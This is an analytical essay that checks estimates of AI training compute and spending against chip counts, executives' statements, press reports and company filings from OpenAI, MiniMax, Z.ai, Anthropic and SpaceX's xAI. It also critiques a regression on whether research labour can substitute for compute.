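An analyst can sometimes argue that a model used more or less compute than another without being able to say how much it used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes this kind of argument about both models' final training runs, for which OpenAI published no compute figures.

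Until about 2024, developers of most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could therefore have beaten GPT-4.5 with a much smaller training run.

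This explains how GPT-5 could have used less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get a better one. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training data take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release something soon.

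The reasoning is plausible, but much of it concerns what OpenAI had reason to do rather than what it did. The dollar amounts add little support. In a footnote, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. That is hard to reconcile with the $200 million in the illustration. Part of the account of GPT-4.5 also comes from the Grok 4 estimate, which has its own problems.

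The conclusion is most sensitive to how quickly OpenAI expanded post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of all the pre-training in the illustration. About eleven months passed between the arrival of the new techniques in September 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The conclusion therefore holds only if Epoch AI is right that shortages of data, time and computing for experiments kept OpenAI well below that pace.

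The definition of training compute could also change the answer. Epoch AI points out that a developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate data for GPT-5, and an analyst counted GPT-4.5's training compute towards GPT-5's total, GPT-5 would by definition have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Some evidence about OpenAI's chips also supports Epoch AI's argument. Each previous GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and the same increase would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP or more. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s would take 146 days to complete that run.

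If all 500,000 chips were H100s and OpenAI used every one for 90 days, it could have reached 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the chip count alone doesn't rule out a run of that size. But Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to serving users. The other 280,000 chips could provide 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and only if OpenAI stopped all its experiments. Josh You said that tying up half the chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". These limits make a tenfold or greater jump over GPT-4.5 unlikely, but they don't show that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had enough chips for a run of GPT-4.5's size on either model.

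### Chip counts as upper limits

A developer can't use more chips than it has access to, so the size of its cluster sets an upper limit on its training compute. This limit is most useful when a run takes up a large share of the available chips, as it would at the upper end of GPT-4's estimated range. The limit is much looser for Grok 4. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Transformer calls this dubious because other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

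Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours is also incompatible with the claim for Grok 4, unless xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. Even at the H100's full 16-bit speed, that many hours would provide less than 10²⁷ FLOP. The cluster was large enough to make the claim possible, though. In the roughly 140 days between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4, 200,000 chips could have provided 670 million chip-hours. Adding the 200 million inferred for Grok 3 gives a ceiling of 870 million, about three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate. At 35% utilization, that would allow 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. xAI surely didn't use every chip on one model for the whole period, but outsiders have no good way to tell how far below the ceiling it stayed.

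Ownership can also be misleading. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a deal that lets Anthropic use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre. An analyst who assigned those chips to xAI because xAI built the data centre would set xAI's ceiling too high and Anthropic's too low. Companies can also spread one training run across several data centres, although this is less efficient, so the size of a developer's largest site isn't a firm limit.

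Power figures often don't provide an independent check. The 2026 AI Index charts the power needed to train frontier models, with Grok 3 above 100 million watts. Epoch AI calculates these figures from the type and number of chips, so using them to confirm the number of chips would be circular. A reading from the electricity supplier would be independent evidence if the analyst knew what else the site was running.

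### Executives' remarks and test scores

Executives sometimes give a rough number when their companies won't publish an exact one. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek and US export controls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Suppose this means between $20 million and $50 million, all spent on H100s or equivalent chips at 35% utilization. The result still depends heavily on the hourly price:

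| Price per chip-hour | Training compute for $20 million | Training compute for $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption for V3) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $5.50 (implied by the AI Index's cost for Llama 3.1 405B) | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Amodei's remark makes a total of 10²⁶ FLOP very unlikely and is strong evidence against a cost of several hundred million dollars, but we can't tell from it whether the model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. He didn't say whether his figure covered only the final run or also failed runs and experiments. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were in line with the normal trend, and a low cost for Anthropic's own model supported his case. His number may still be right, but this is a reason to want confirmation from someone with no stake in the argument.

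Amodei's remark is still more useful than Sam Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, because it gives rough lower and upper limits on the cost. Altman gave only a minimum, so almost any higher figure is consistent with his statement.

Test scores provide a weaker limit. A model that does very well is unlikely to have used a tiny amount of compute, unless its developer has found much more efficient methods than anyone else. But a mediocre score doesn't rule out a very large run. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An estimate of Grok 4's compute based on its scores would probably have been too low. Epoch AI didn't use scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models.

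These checks work best together when they rely on different evidence. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, benchmark imputation relies on test scores, while Amodei's remark relies on Anthropic's knowledge of its spending, so agreement between them would support both. For Grok 4, the cost, energy and carbon estimates all come from one guess about chip-hours, so adding more estimates of this kind wouldn't make that guess more reliable.

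### A wide range or a blank?

Epoch AI leaves many fields empty when developers disclose little. Among the 27 closed systems that Costa examined, 19 had no compute figure. When there is enough evidence for a rough estimate, Epoch AI publishes one and marks it with a confidence label.

The parameter counts in the 2026 AI Index support including estimates for models whose developers don't disclose figures. Frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts, and in the remaining data the largest models seem to have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years. Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates growth. The same chapter shows training compute still rising, because Epoch AI could estimate it for some models whose developers had reported nothing. Without those estimates, compute would also have misleadingly appeared to level off.

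Even a very wide range is sometimes enough to tell which of two models used more compute. The Speculative range for GPT-4 extends a factor of 31 either side of the estimate, but its lower end, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, is still more than twice the compute of GPT-3. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI used more compute for GPT-4.

The practice works only if readers see the range. In the 2026 AI Index, GPT-4 appears as a named point on charts of dataset size and training time, next to Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published the details. Stanford HAI includes a footnote on how Epoch AI estimates compute. It also warns that comparisons between American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers haven't reported their compute. These warnings are useful, but readers still can't tell which points on a chart are well supported and which are speculative.

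Some figures even look more precise as they are repeated. The figure of 72,816 tonnes has five significant digits, although it depends on a guess about chip-hours and on the power rating of a different chip. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of the report's main findings, repeats the number and calls it an estimate, but doesn't give a range. A range of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 tonnes would have better described the uncertainty in the electricity and carbon rates alone.

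Epoch AI shares the fault with republishers, because its own page on Grok 4 opens with single figures for electricity, cost, water and emissions, and mentions the uncertainty in the chip-hours only at the end. Even the margin of error for Epoch's most reliable label, a factor of three either way, would turn the $490 million cost estimate into a range from about $160 million to $1.5 billion.

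## What do company accounts and stock-market filings show?

Company accounts record a company's total spending on computing, so they provide a check on training-cost estimates that doesn't require knowing a model's chip-hours. A company's training runs in a given period can't have cost more than its total computing bill for that period. If the estimates for those runs add up to more than the bill, at least one of them is too high.

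When a company reports R&D compute separately from the cost of running models for customers, its accounts set a lower ceiling on training cost and so provide a stricter check on an estimate. The analyst has to use accounts from the period when the company paid for training, which is months before it released the model. The estimate and the accounts also have to price compute the same way, because a company that rents its chips records the rent, while one that owns them records depreciation, the yearly loss in the hardware's value.

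### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final training runs. This breakdown relies heavily on press reports. Epoch AI took the total from articles in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years".

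The last item, $1 billion, is amortized, so it was only 2024's share of a larger research bill. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI was spreading the bill over two years, which makes the full bill $2 billion and brings R&D compute to $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over three years, R&D compute was $6 billion, and the final runs' share of it was 8% rather than just under 10%.

The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses. Together these imply that OpenAI spent much more than $4 billion, which is consistent with a computing bill of around $6 billion but also with several other totals.

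The $500 million for final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cluster size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The low ends of all three ranges give a cost of $130 million, the high ends give $1.2 billion, and the midpoints on a logarithmic scale give about $390 million. Epoch AI used even wider ranges for the other models, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo.

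The exact share is therefore uncertain, but Epoch AI's broader conclusion is much more likely to hold, because even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, that would have been less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's "reported" cloud spending for 2024 as $6.8 billion, but the amounts in the press add up to $5.8 billion. The extra $1 billion matches the adjustment for two-year amortization, so about a seventh of the figure is probably Epoch AI's own assumption, now labeled as reported spending.

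OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its later spending is also known only from reports. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cited a report that the year's cloud bill would exceed $15 billion, and Epoch AI now uses $16.3 billion. An audited statement for 2025 later leaked to the writer Ed Zitron. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says the statement showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. This is roughly consistent with a $16.3 billion cloud bill, but the check is imprecise because OpenAI also rented from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

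### MiniMax and Z.ai

Better evidence came in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong. Each had to publish a prospectus, which sets out a company's finances for investors. Both reported their R&D compute spending and had published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the cost of the final training runs as well as the total.

Denain and Wu compared the two in March 2026. Neither prospectus covered the whole of 2025, so they took the latest 12 months available and matched them to models released in a 12-month window starting one quarter later:

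| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Release dates of models | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

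To convert training compute into dollars, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. For each draw, they sampled a utilization, a price per chip-hour, and a value for any undisclosed training compute. They applied the same price and utilization to all the models in a draw, reasoning that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model. This widens the resulting range, because a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them, so the errors can't cancel out. When a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

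MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute MiniMax didn't disclose. Denain and Wu guessed that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. That tendency is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what a particular run cost.

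Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, which implies about $17 million for all the other final runs. Adding the low and high ends of the range for Hailuo 02 to that $17 million gives shares of 16% and 48%, so final runs would be a minority of the spending even at the upper end. The 12.2% underestimates the share for the rest of the company, because Denain and Wu excluded Hailuo's final runs but couldn't exclude the research behind them.

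The totals are also hard to reconcile with a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending, which lists R&D compute of $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025. If both sets of figures are right, MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024, and Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. Neither seems likely, so one of the two analyses probably has a period wrong or uses a different definition. If the companies had spent at the 2025 rate for the full 12 months, the totals would be about $189 million for MiniMax and $366 million for Z.ai, and final runs would account for 17% and 7% of them. That would strengthen the conclusion that final runs take a minority of the money.

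Z.ai's R&D figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not the equipment that Z.ai owns or leases, so here too the true total is somewhat higher and the final runs' share somewhat lower.

These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations would be higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently, losing time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If research at OpenAI achieved half the utilization of the final runs, for example, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would correspond to about 18% of operations.

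Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs because they can skip experiments by copying what works elsewhere. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't. MiniMax only stands out because of the guess for Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell.

All three companies spent between about four and ten times as much on total R&D compute as on the final training runs. Cottier and colleagues had used a multiplier of 1.2 to 4 to cover the experiments and failed attempts behind a single model. The two ranges are compatible because a company's R&D also includes models it never releases and research for future ones. Estimating a company's total R&D compute spending requires the larger multiplier.

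### How accurate were the estimates for Anthropic?

Anthropic's accounts allow a rare test of figures that Epoch AI had already published. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the American form for a first sale of shares, on 26 October 2026. Reuters, which had seen a draft a month earlier, reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026).

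Epoch AI's earlier figures came from The Information. They put Anthropic's computing bill at $6.8 billion for 2025, made up of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running models. Epoch AI worked out the second amount from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. These are the comparisons that the accounts make possible:

| | Figure from press reports | Figure from the accounts | Error |
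|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Total operating expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion | About 2% too low |
| Fees to cloud partners, 2025 | $360 million | About $351 million | 3% too high |
| Computing, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion (planned) | About $5.6 billion | 8% too high |

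The fees are the share that Amazon and Google keep when they sell Anthropic's models through their own platforms. The $351 million figure comes from a Reuters analysis of the draft, published in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The 7% error is much smaller than the factors of three and ten that Epoch AI allows for single models. Epoch AI's chip documentation gave a 90% range of $5.67 billion to $8.16 billion for 2025, and the true figure falls well inside it. Its estimate for 2024 was $2.5 billion. A threefold rise to $7.33 billion in 2025 implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, but "threefold" is too rough to measure the error exactly.

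This result mainly supports the journalists' reporting. The Information's figures apparently came from Anthropic's internal numbers, so Epoch AI didn't have to estimate the spending from chips or test scores. The result therefore gives some reason to trust similar press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but it doesn't show that estimates of any model's training compute are accurate.

The estimate for total expenses was much worse. Epoch AI added the reported loss to the revenue, but the loss came from projections that The Information called "optimistic", and it excluded depreciation and some other accounting charges. As a result, Epoch AI's figures implied that computing made up 70% of Anthropic's expenses, when the true share was 58%. Anthropic's non-computing expenses were $5.3 billion, not the $2.9 billion implied by Epoch AI's figures.

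### Spending by quarter

The accounts also show how quickly the bill was growing within each year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives totals of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $2.08 per dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $11,555 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so the computing must have cost about $5.6 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that this was a rise of 300% on the year before, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* that spending over the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. Those figures are enough to work out every quarter:

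| Quarter | Computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.8 billion |

Anthropic's reported spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, yet according to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data centre capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI left this discrepancy unresolved but offered several possible explanations, including that Anthropic had added most of its capacity late in 2025. The quarterly figures support that explanation, since about 40% of Anthropic's 2025 spending came in the last three months of the year. They don't rule out the others, such as Anthropic's use of cheaper chips from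 Amazon and Google.

The jump in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to interpret because prices changed too. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's spending that quarter went on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's bill was at these higher prices, so the number of chips in use must have grown more slowly than the spending.

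Another contract from 2026 suggests that rental prices had risen. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. Epoch AI estimates that these are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. An analyst who assumed the usual $2 would conclude that Google was renting more than twice as much computing power as it really was.

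### Training, research or customers?

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

The last category makes the figure less useful as a measure of R&D compute. According to Financial Express, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so the company must use its own models a great deal. An analyst can't separate that internal use from training, and it's debatable whether internal use should count as research.

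Anthropic also decides how to divide the cost of its chips among serving customers, training and research, and it doesn't disclose its method. It runs the chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If it moved a tenth of the total cost from research to customers, the reported cost of serving customers would rise by 38%, even though the chips were doing the same work.

Anthropic also doesn't break the spending down by model or publish its models' parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. The calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai therefore can't be repeated for Anthropic, even though its accounts are in some ways more detailed than theirs.

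If Anthropic devoted the same share of its training spending to final runs as the other companies did, between 9.6% and 22.6%, then final runs cost $390 million to $930 million of the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training in 2025. This estimate assumes that Anthropic divides its budget as OpenAI did a year earlier, or as a company with a thirtieth of Anthropic's spending does, and it gives no figure for any single model.

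The accounts set only a loose upper limit on training compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, $4.1 billion would pay for about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s. No Anthropic model trained with that budget can have used more than this, but the limit is more than 250 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for Epoch AI's list of the largest models. An estimate for a model on that list could be ten times too high and still fall below the limit.

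### Totals that changed from one version to the next

The first public version of Anthropic's IPO filing left some totals blank, including the value of its commitments to buy computing in future. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that MarketWatch put the potential spending at up to $807 billion, and that Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. A week later Anthropic filed an amendment with its own total, about $895.4 billion.

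The outside sums were 10% to 13% lower, but not all of the difference was error. Anthropic's total includes deals that the first version didn't describe, and its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the amended version.

The draft that Reuters saw gave an older total of $518 billion. IBTimes UK reports this as spending over a decade, while The Korea Times says Anthropic plans to spend it in the coming year. The Korea Times account can't be right, since $518 billion is about 41 times the company's operating expenses for 2025. Anthropic was still revising the document on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so analysts who use these figures need to record which version they came from, as with copies of Epoch AI's database.

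Commitments are also a poor guide to training compute. They cover capacity that Anthropic will receive over many years, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it will go to training.

### SpaceX's figures for xAI

xAI's finances appear in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May 2026, because SpaceX had bought the company. They are harder to use than Anthropic's, since xAI owns most of its chips and shares a business segment with X, the social network formerly called Twitter.

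The most widely quoted number is the segment's loss, which grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. That loss includes X's revenue and costs, so it doesn't measure spending on AI models. SpaceX's capital spending on AI is a closer measure. Tunguz, in *spacex s1 analysis*, puts it at $12.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of the company's total capital spending, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports another $7.72 billion for the first quarter of 2026. But the machines bought with this money last for years. The $12.7 billion comes to about $2.1 billion a year if spread over six years, or $3.2 billion a year over four.

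Epoch AI found that depreciation on SpaceX's AI chips rose by $1.673 billion in 2025, and that the company's spending on infrastructure and cloud computing for AI rose by about $1.85 billion. SpaceX didn't give the 2024 amounts, so the increases show only that the two together came to at least about $3.5 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, $490 million, is 14% of that minimum. Assuming much heavier reinforcement learning raises the estimate to $800 million. xAI's cluster could have supplied at most 870 million chip-hours, which would cost about $1.7 billion at $2 an hour, half of the minimum. All three figures are consistent with the accounts, so we can't use the accounts to determine which is closest to the truth.

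SpaceX's statements about its machines are more informative than its spending figures, partly because chip counts avoid the uncertainty about prices. The statements helped Epoch AI establish that xAI's first large data centre had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 90% range for xAI's total capacity at that date is 587,000 to 787,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is 1.3 times the bottom, compared with twice the bottom for Anthropic, where Epoch AI relied mainly on the leaked OpenAI memo.

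Anthropic has rented that first data centre since May 2026, along with part of a second, for $1.25 billion a month at the full rate. SpaceX records the depreciation on those chips and Anthropic records the rent, so adding the two companies' computing costs would count the same chips twice.

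## What happens when sources are joined and missing years are filled?

A researcher who wants to study AI companies over a decade needs a value for every company in every year. Neither the model databases nor the company accounts provide that, so researchers build their own tables. They join figures from different sources or definitions into one series, which is called splicing, and they carry values forward by filling a missing year with the previous year's figure. Both methods can be reasonable, but they can also create patterns that look like findings about the companies.

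### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research, because a company could then run many artificial researchers but would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Research could speed up dramatically if careful thinking can replace experiments, but the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips if every idea needs a large experiment.

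Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, companies use them in fixed proportions whatever the prices. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion in software progress on a fixed stock of chips is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it would require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better, which they consider fairly implausible.

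They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using one row of data per company per year. Their results table gives the number of rows as 27, but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

Their baseline model is

ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ compute price)

Research compute here means computing for experiments. The constant can differ between companies, so a lasting difference between OpenAI and DeepMind doesn't affect σ.

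Because bigger AI models may need bigger experiments, the alternative model replaces research compute with the number of "frontier experiments" a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This adds the term (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) to the right-hand side of the rearranged equation.

The two models give opposite answers:

| Data | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
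|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Whitfill and Wu interpret it as strong complementarity. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. However, the estimate in the last row is 0.89, which is below 1 and, with a standard error of about 0.1, not statistically distinguishable from it. The baseline finding that labour and compute are substitutes therefore depends on how the compute was priced.

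### Where the numbers came from

Each variable in the panel includes some joining, filling or assumption:

| Variable | Source | Filled or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI's notable models, added up by year | Years without a major release carried forward |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The same ratio for every company and year |
| Headcount | PitchBook, a business database | A constant share of research staff |
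| Wages | Company accounts, job advertisements, salary sites, visa data and news | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Compute price | Epoch AI's data on cloud rental prices | Which chips each company used |

The one-third ratio comes from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024, so at most one of the 27 values for research compute uses a ratio reported for its own company and year. Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable.

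### What the one-third rule does

The effect of the rule follows from a few lines of algebra. Write R for research compute, T for training compute, H for headcount and P for the wage divided by the compute price. Setting R = T ÷ 3 turns the left-hand side of both models into

ln R − ln H = ln T − ln 3 − ln H

The intercept absorbs the constant ln 3, so the choice of one third does not affect σ. A ratio of one half or ten would give the same σ, as long as it was the same in every row.

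In the frontier-experiments model, ln T is also on the right-hand side as a control. The regression can therefore explain the ln T on the left perfectly, using the ln T on the right, and has no need of P to do it. Only −ln H is left for P to explain:

estimated σ = −(slope of ln H on ln P, holding T fixed)

So the estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was about 1% higher when the relative price of labour was 10% higher. The estimate uses no independent information about research compute. Training compute is on both sides of the equation, which also helps explain why the model appears to account for 98% of the variation in the data.

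Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" because they are in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. But σ is supposed to measure how two inputs respond to prices, and the number of frontier experiments is one of them. With that number fixed, the regression can only show how headcount, the other input, varied.

The baseline model has a milder version of the problem. Its σ is the slope of ln T on ln P minus the slope of ln H on ln P, so it measures how *training* compute per employee moved with prices. That pattern is real, but it answers the original question only if research compute followed training compute.

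The rule also undermines a test that Whitfill and Wu use to compare the models. They argue that if the baseline were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change σ, yet σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. With independent data on research compute, this would be evidence against the baseline. But here the control is a copy of part of the outcome variable, so adding it would change the estimate even if the baseline were right, unless the baseline fitted the data exactly.

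### Years without a major release

A company usually still trains models in a year when it releases none, since it may be working on its next one. Carrying the last value forward gives that year the previous year's compute, while headcount, wages and chip prices keep changing.

The damage depends on where the gap is. Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year, while its headcount and the relative price of labour each grow by 50%. Fitting the baseline model to three years of data gives these results:

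| Training compute in years 1, 2 and 3 | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16 (no gaps) | 2.4 |
| 1, 1, 16 (year 2 carried forward) | 2.4 |
| 1, 4, 4 (year 3 carried forward) | 0.7 |

Filling a gap in the middle doesn't change the estimate in this example, because the slope through three evenly spaced points depends only on the first and last. Filling a gap at the end changes the estimate from substitutes to complements. Whitfill and Wu's results hardly changed when they left out 2024, so values carried forward into that year are unlikely to explain them. But none of their published tests specifically leaves out the filled years, and they don't list which years those are. They posted their main data file online, so someone else could try that test.

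Adding up the compute of all a company's models in a year can hide another kind of gap, because a model without a compute figure presumably adds nothing to the total. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, for example, so a sum for OpenAI in 2024 would leave it out. The total would still look complete, and nothing would have to be carried forward, because other OpenAI models from that year do have figures.

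Poor data on training compute also affects the frontier-experiments model, where training compute is the control. Companies tended to hire as they scaled up, and compute became cheaper over the same years. If the control is inaccurate, some of the hiring that came with scaling will look like an effect of prices. This makes the headcount slope too high and σ too low, which could partly explain the impossible negative value.

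### Wages from two kinds of source

DeepMind's accounts cover 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. For those years, Whitfill and Wu divided total spending on staff by headcount. For other years, they looked for the salary of a mid-level research scientist on job and salary sites. Their data therefore combine the average pay of everyone at a company in some years with the salary of one kind of employee in others.

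OpenAI's series switches from one source to another between 2018 and 2019. Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't matter whether they use salary or total pay if the ratio between them is constant. That is true within a single source, but when two sources are joined, the ratio used to convert between them must also be correct. If salaries were 60% of total pay at OpenAI, converting the total pay in its accounts at 40% would make salaries up to 2018 a third too low. Wages would then appear to jump by 50% in 2019, even if nobody had received a raise. Allowing each company its own constant ratio doesn't help, because the jump happens within one company.

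Joining wages from different sources probably doesn't drive the findings. The DeepMind-only test uses wages from the accounts for all but one of its 11 years, and it gives a σ of 2.30 in the baseline model and −0.01 in the other, close to the main results.

Headcount may be a bigger problem, because the frontier-experiments estimate depends directly on the headcount slope and PitchBook doesn't separate researchers from sales or product staff. If, at a given level of training compute, the researchers' share of staff fell by a modest 10% each time the relative price of labour doubled, counting only researchers would change σ from −0.10 to +0.05. The estimate would still be far below 1, but it would no longer be theoretically impossible.

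### The $30 million check

By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research in 2023 and 2024. A reader of an online version of their analysis estimated that this research compute cost about $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, more than 30 times as much.

Training with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $21 million on H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, so the $30 million price is not the problem and is, if anything, high.

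Most of the gap arises because the two sources define training differently. The one-third ratio compares $1 billion of research compute with $3 billion of "training" in the press report. The reader noted that $3 billion would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that training may have been experiments. But Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to Epoch AI's compute figures, which cover only final training runs. Epoch AI's own breakdown puts final runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs, which is 27 times the one-third ratio.

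Timing adds to the gap. OpenAI paid for much of GPT-4.5's training in 2024 but released the model in 2025, so a panel ending in 2024 omits that compute if its data are organised by release date.

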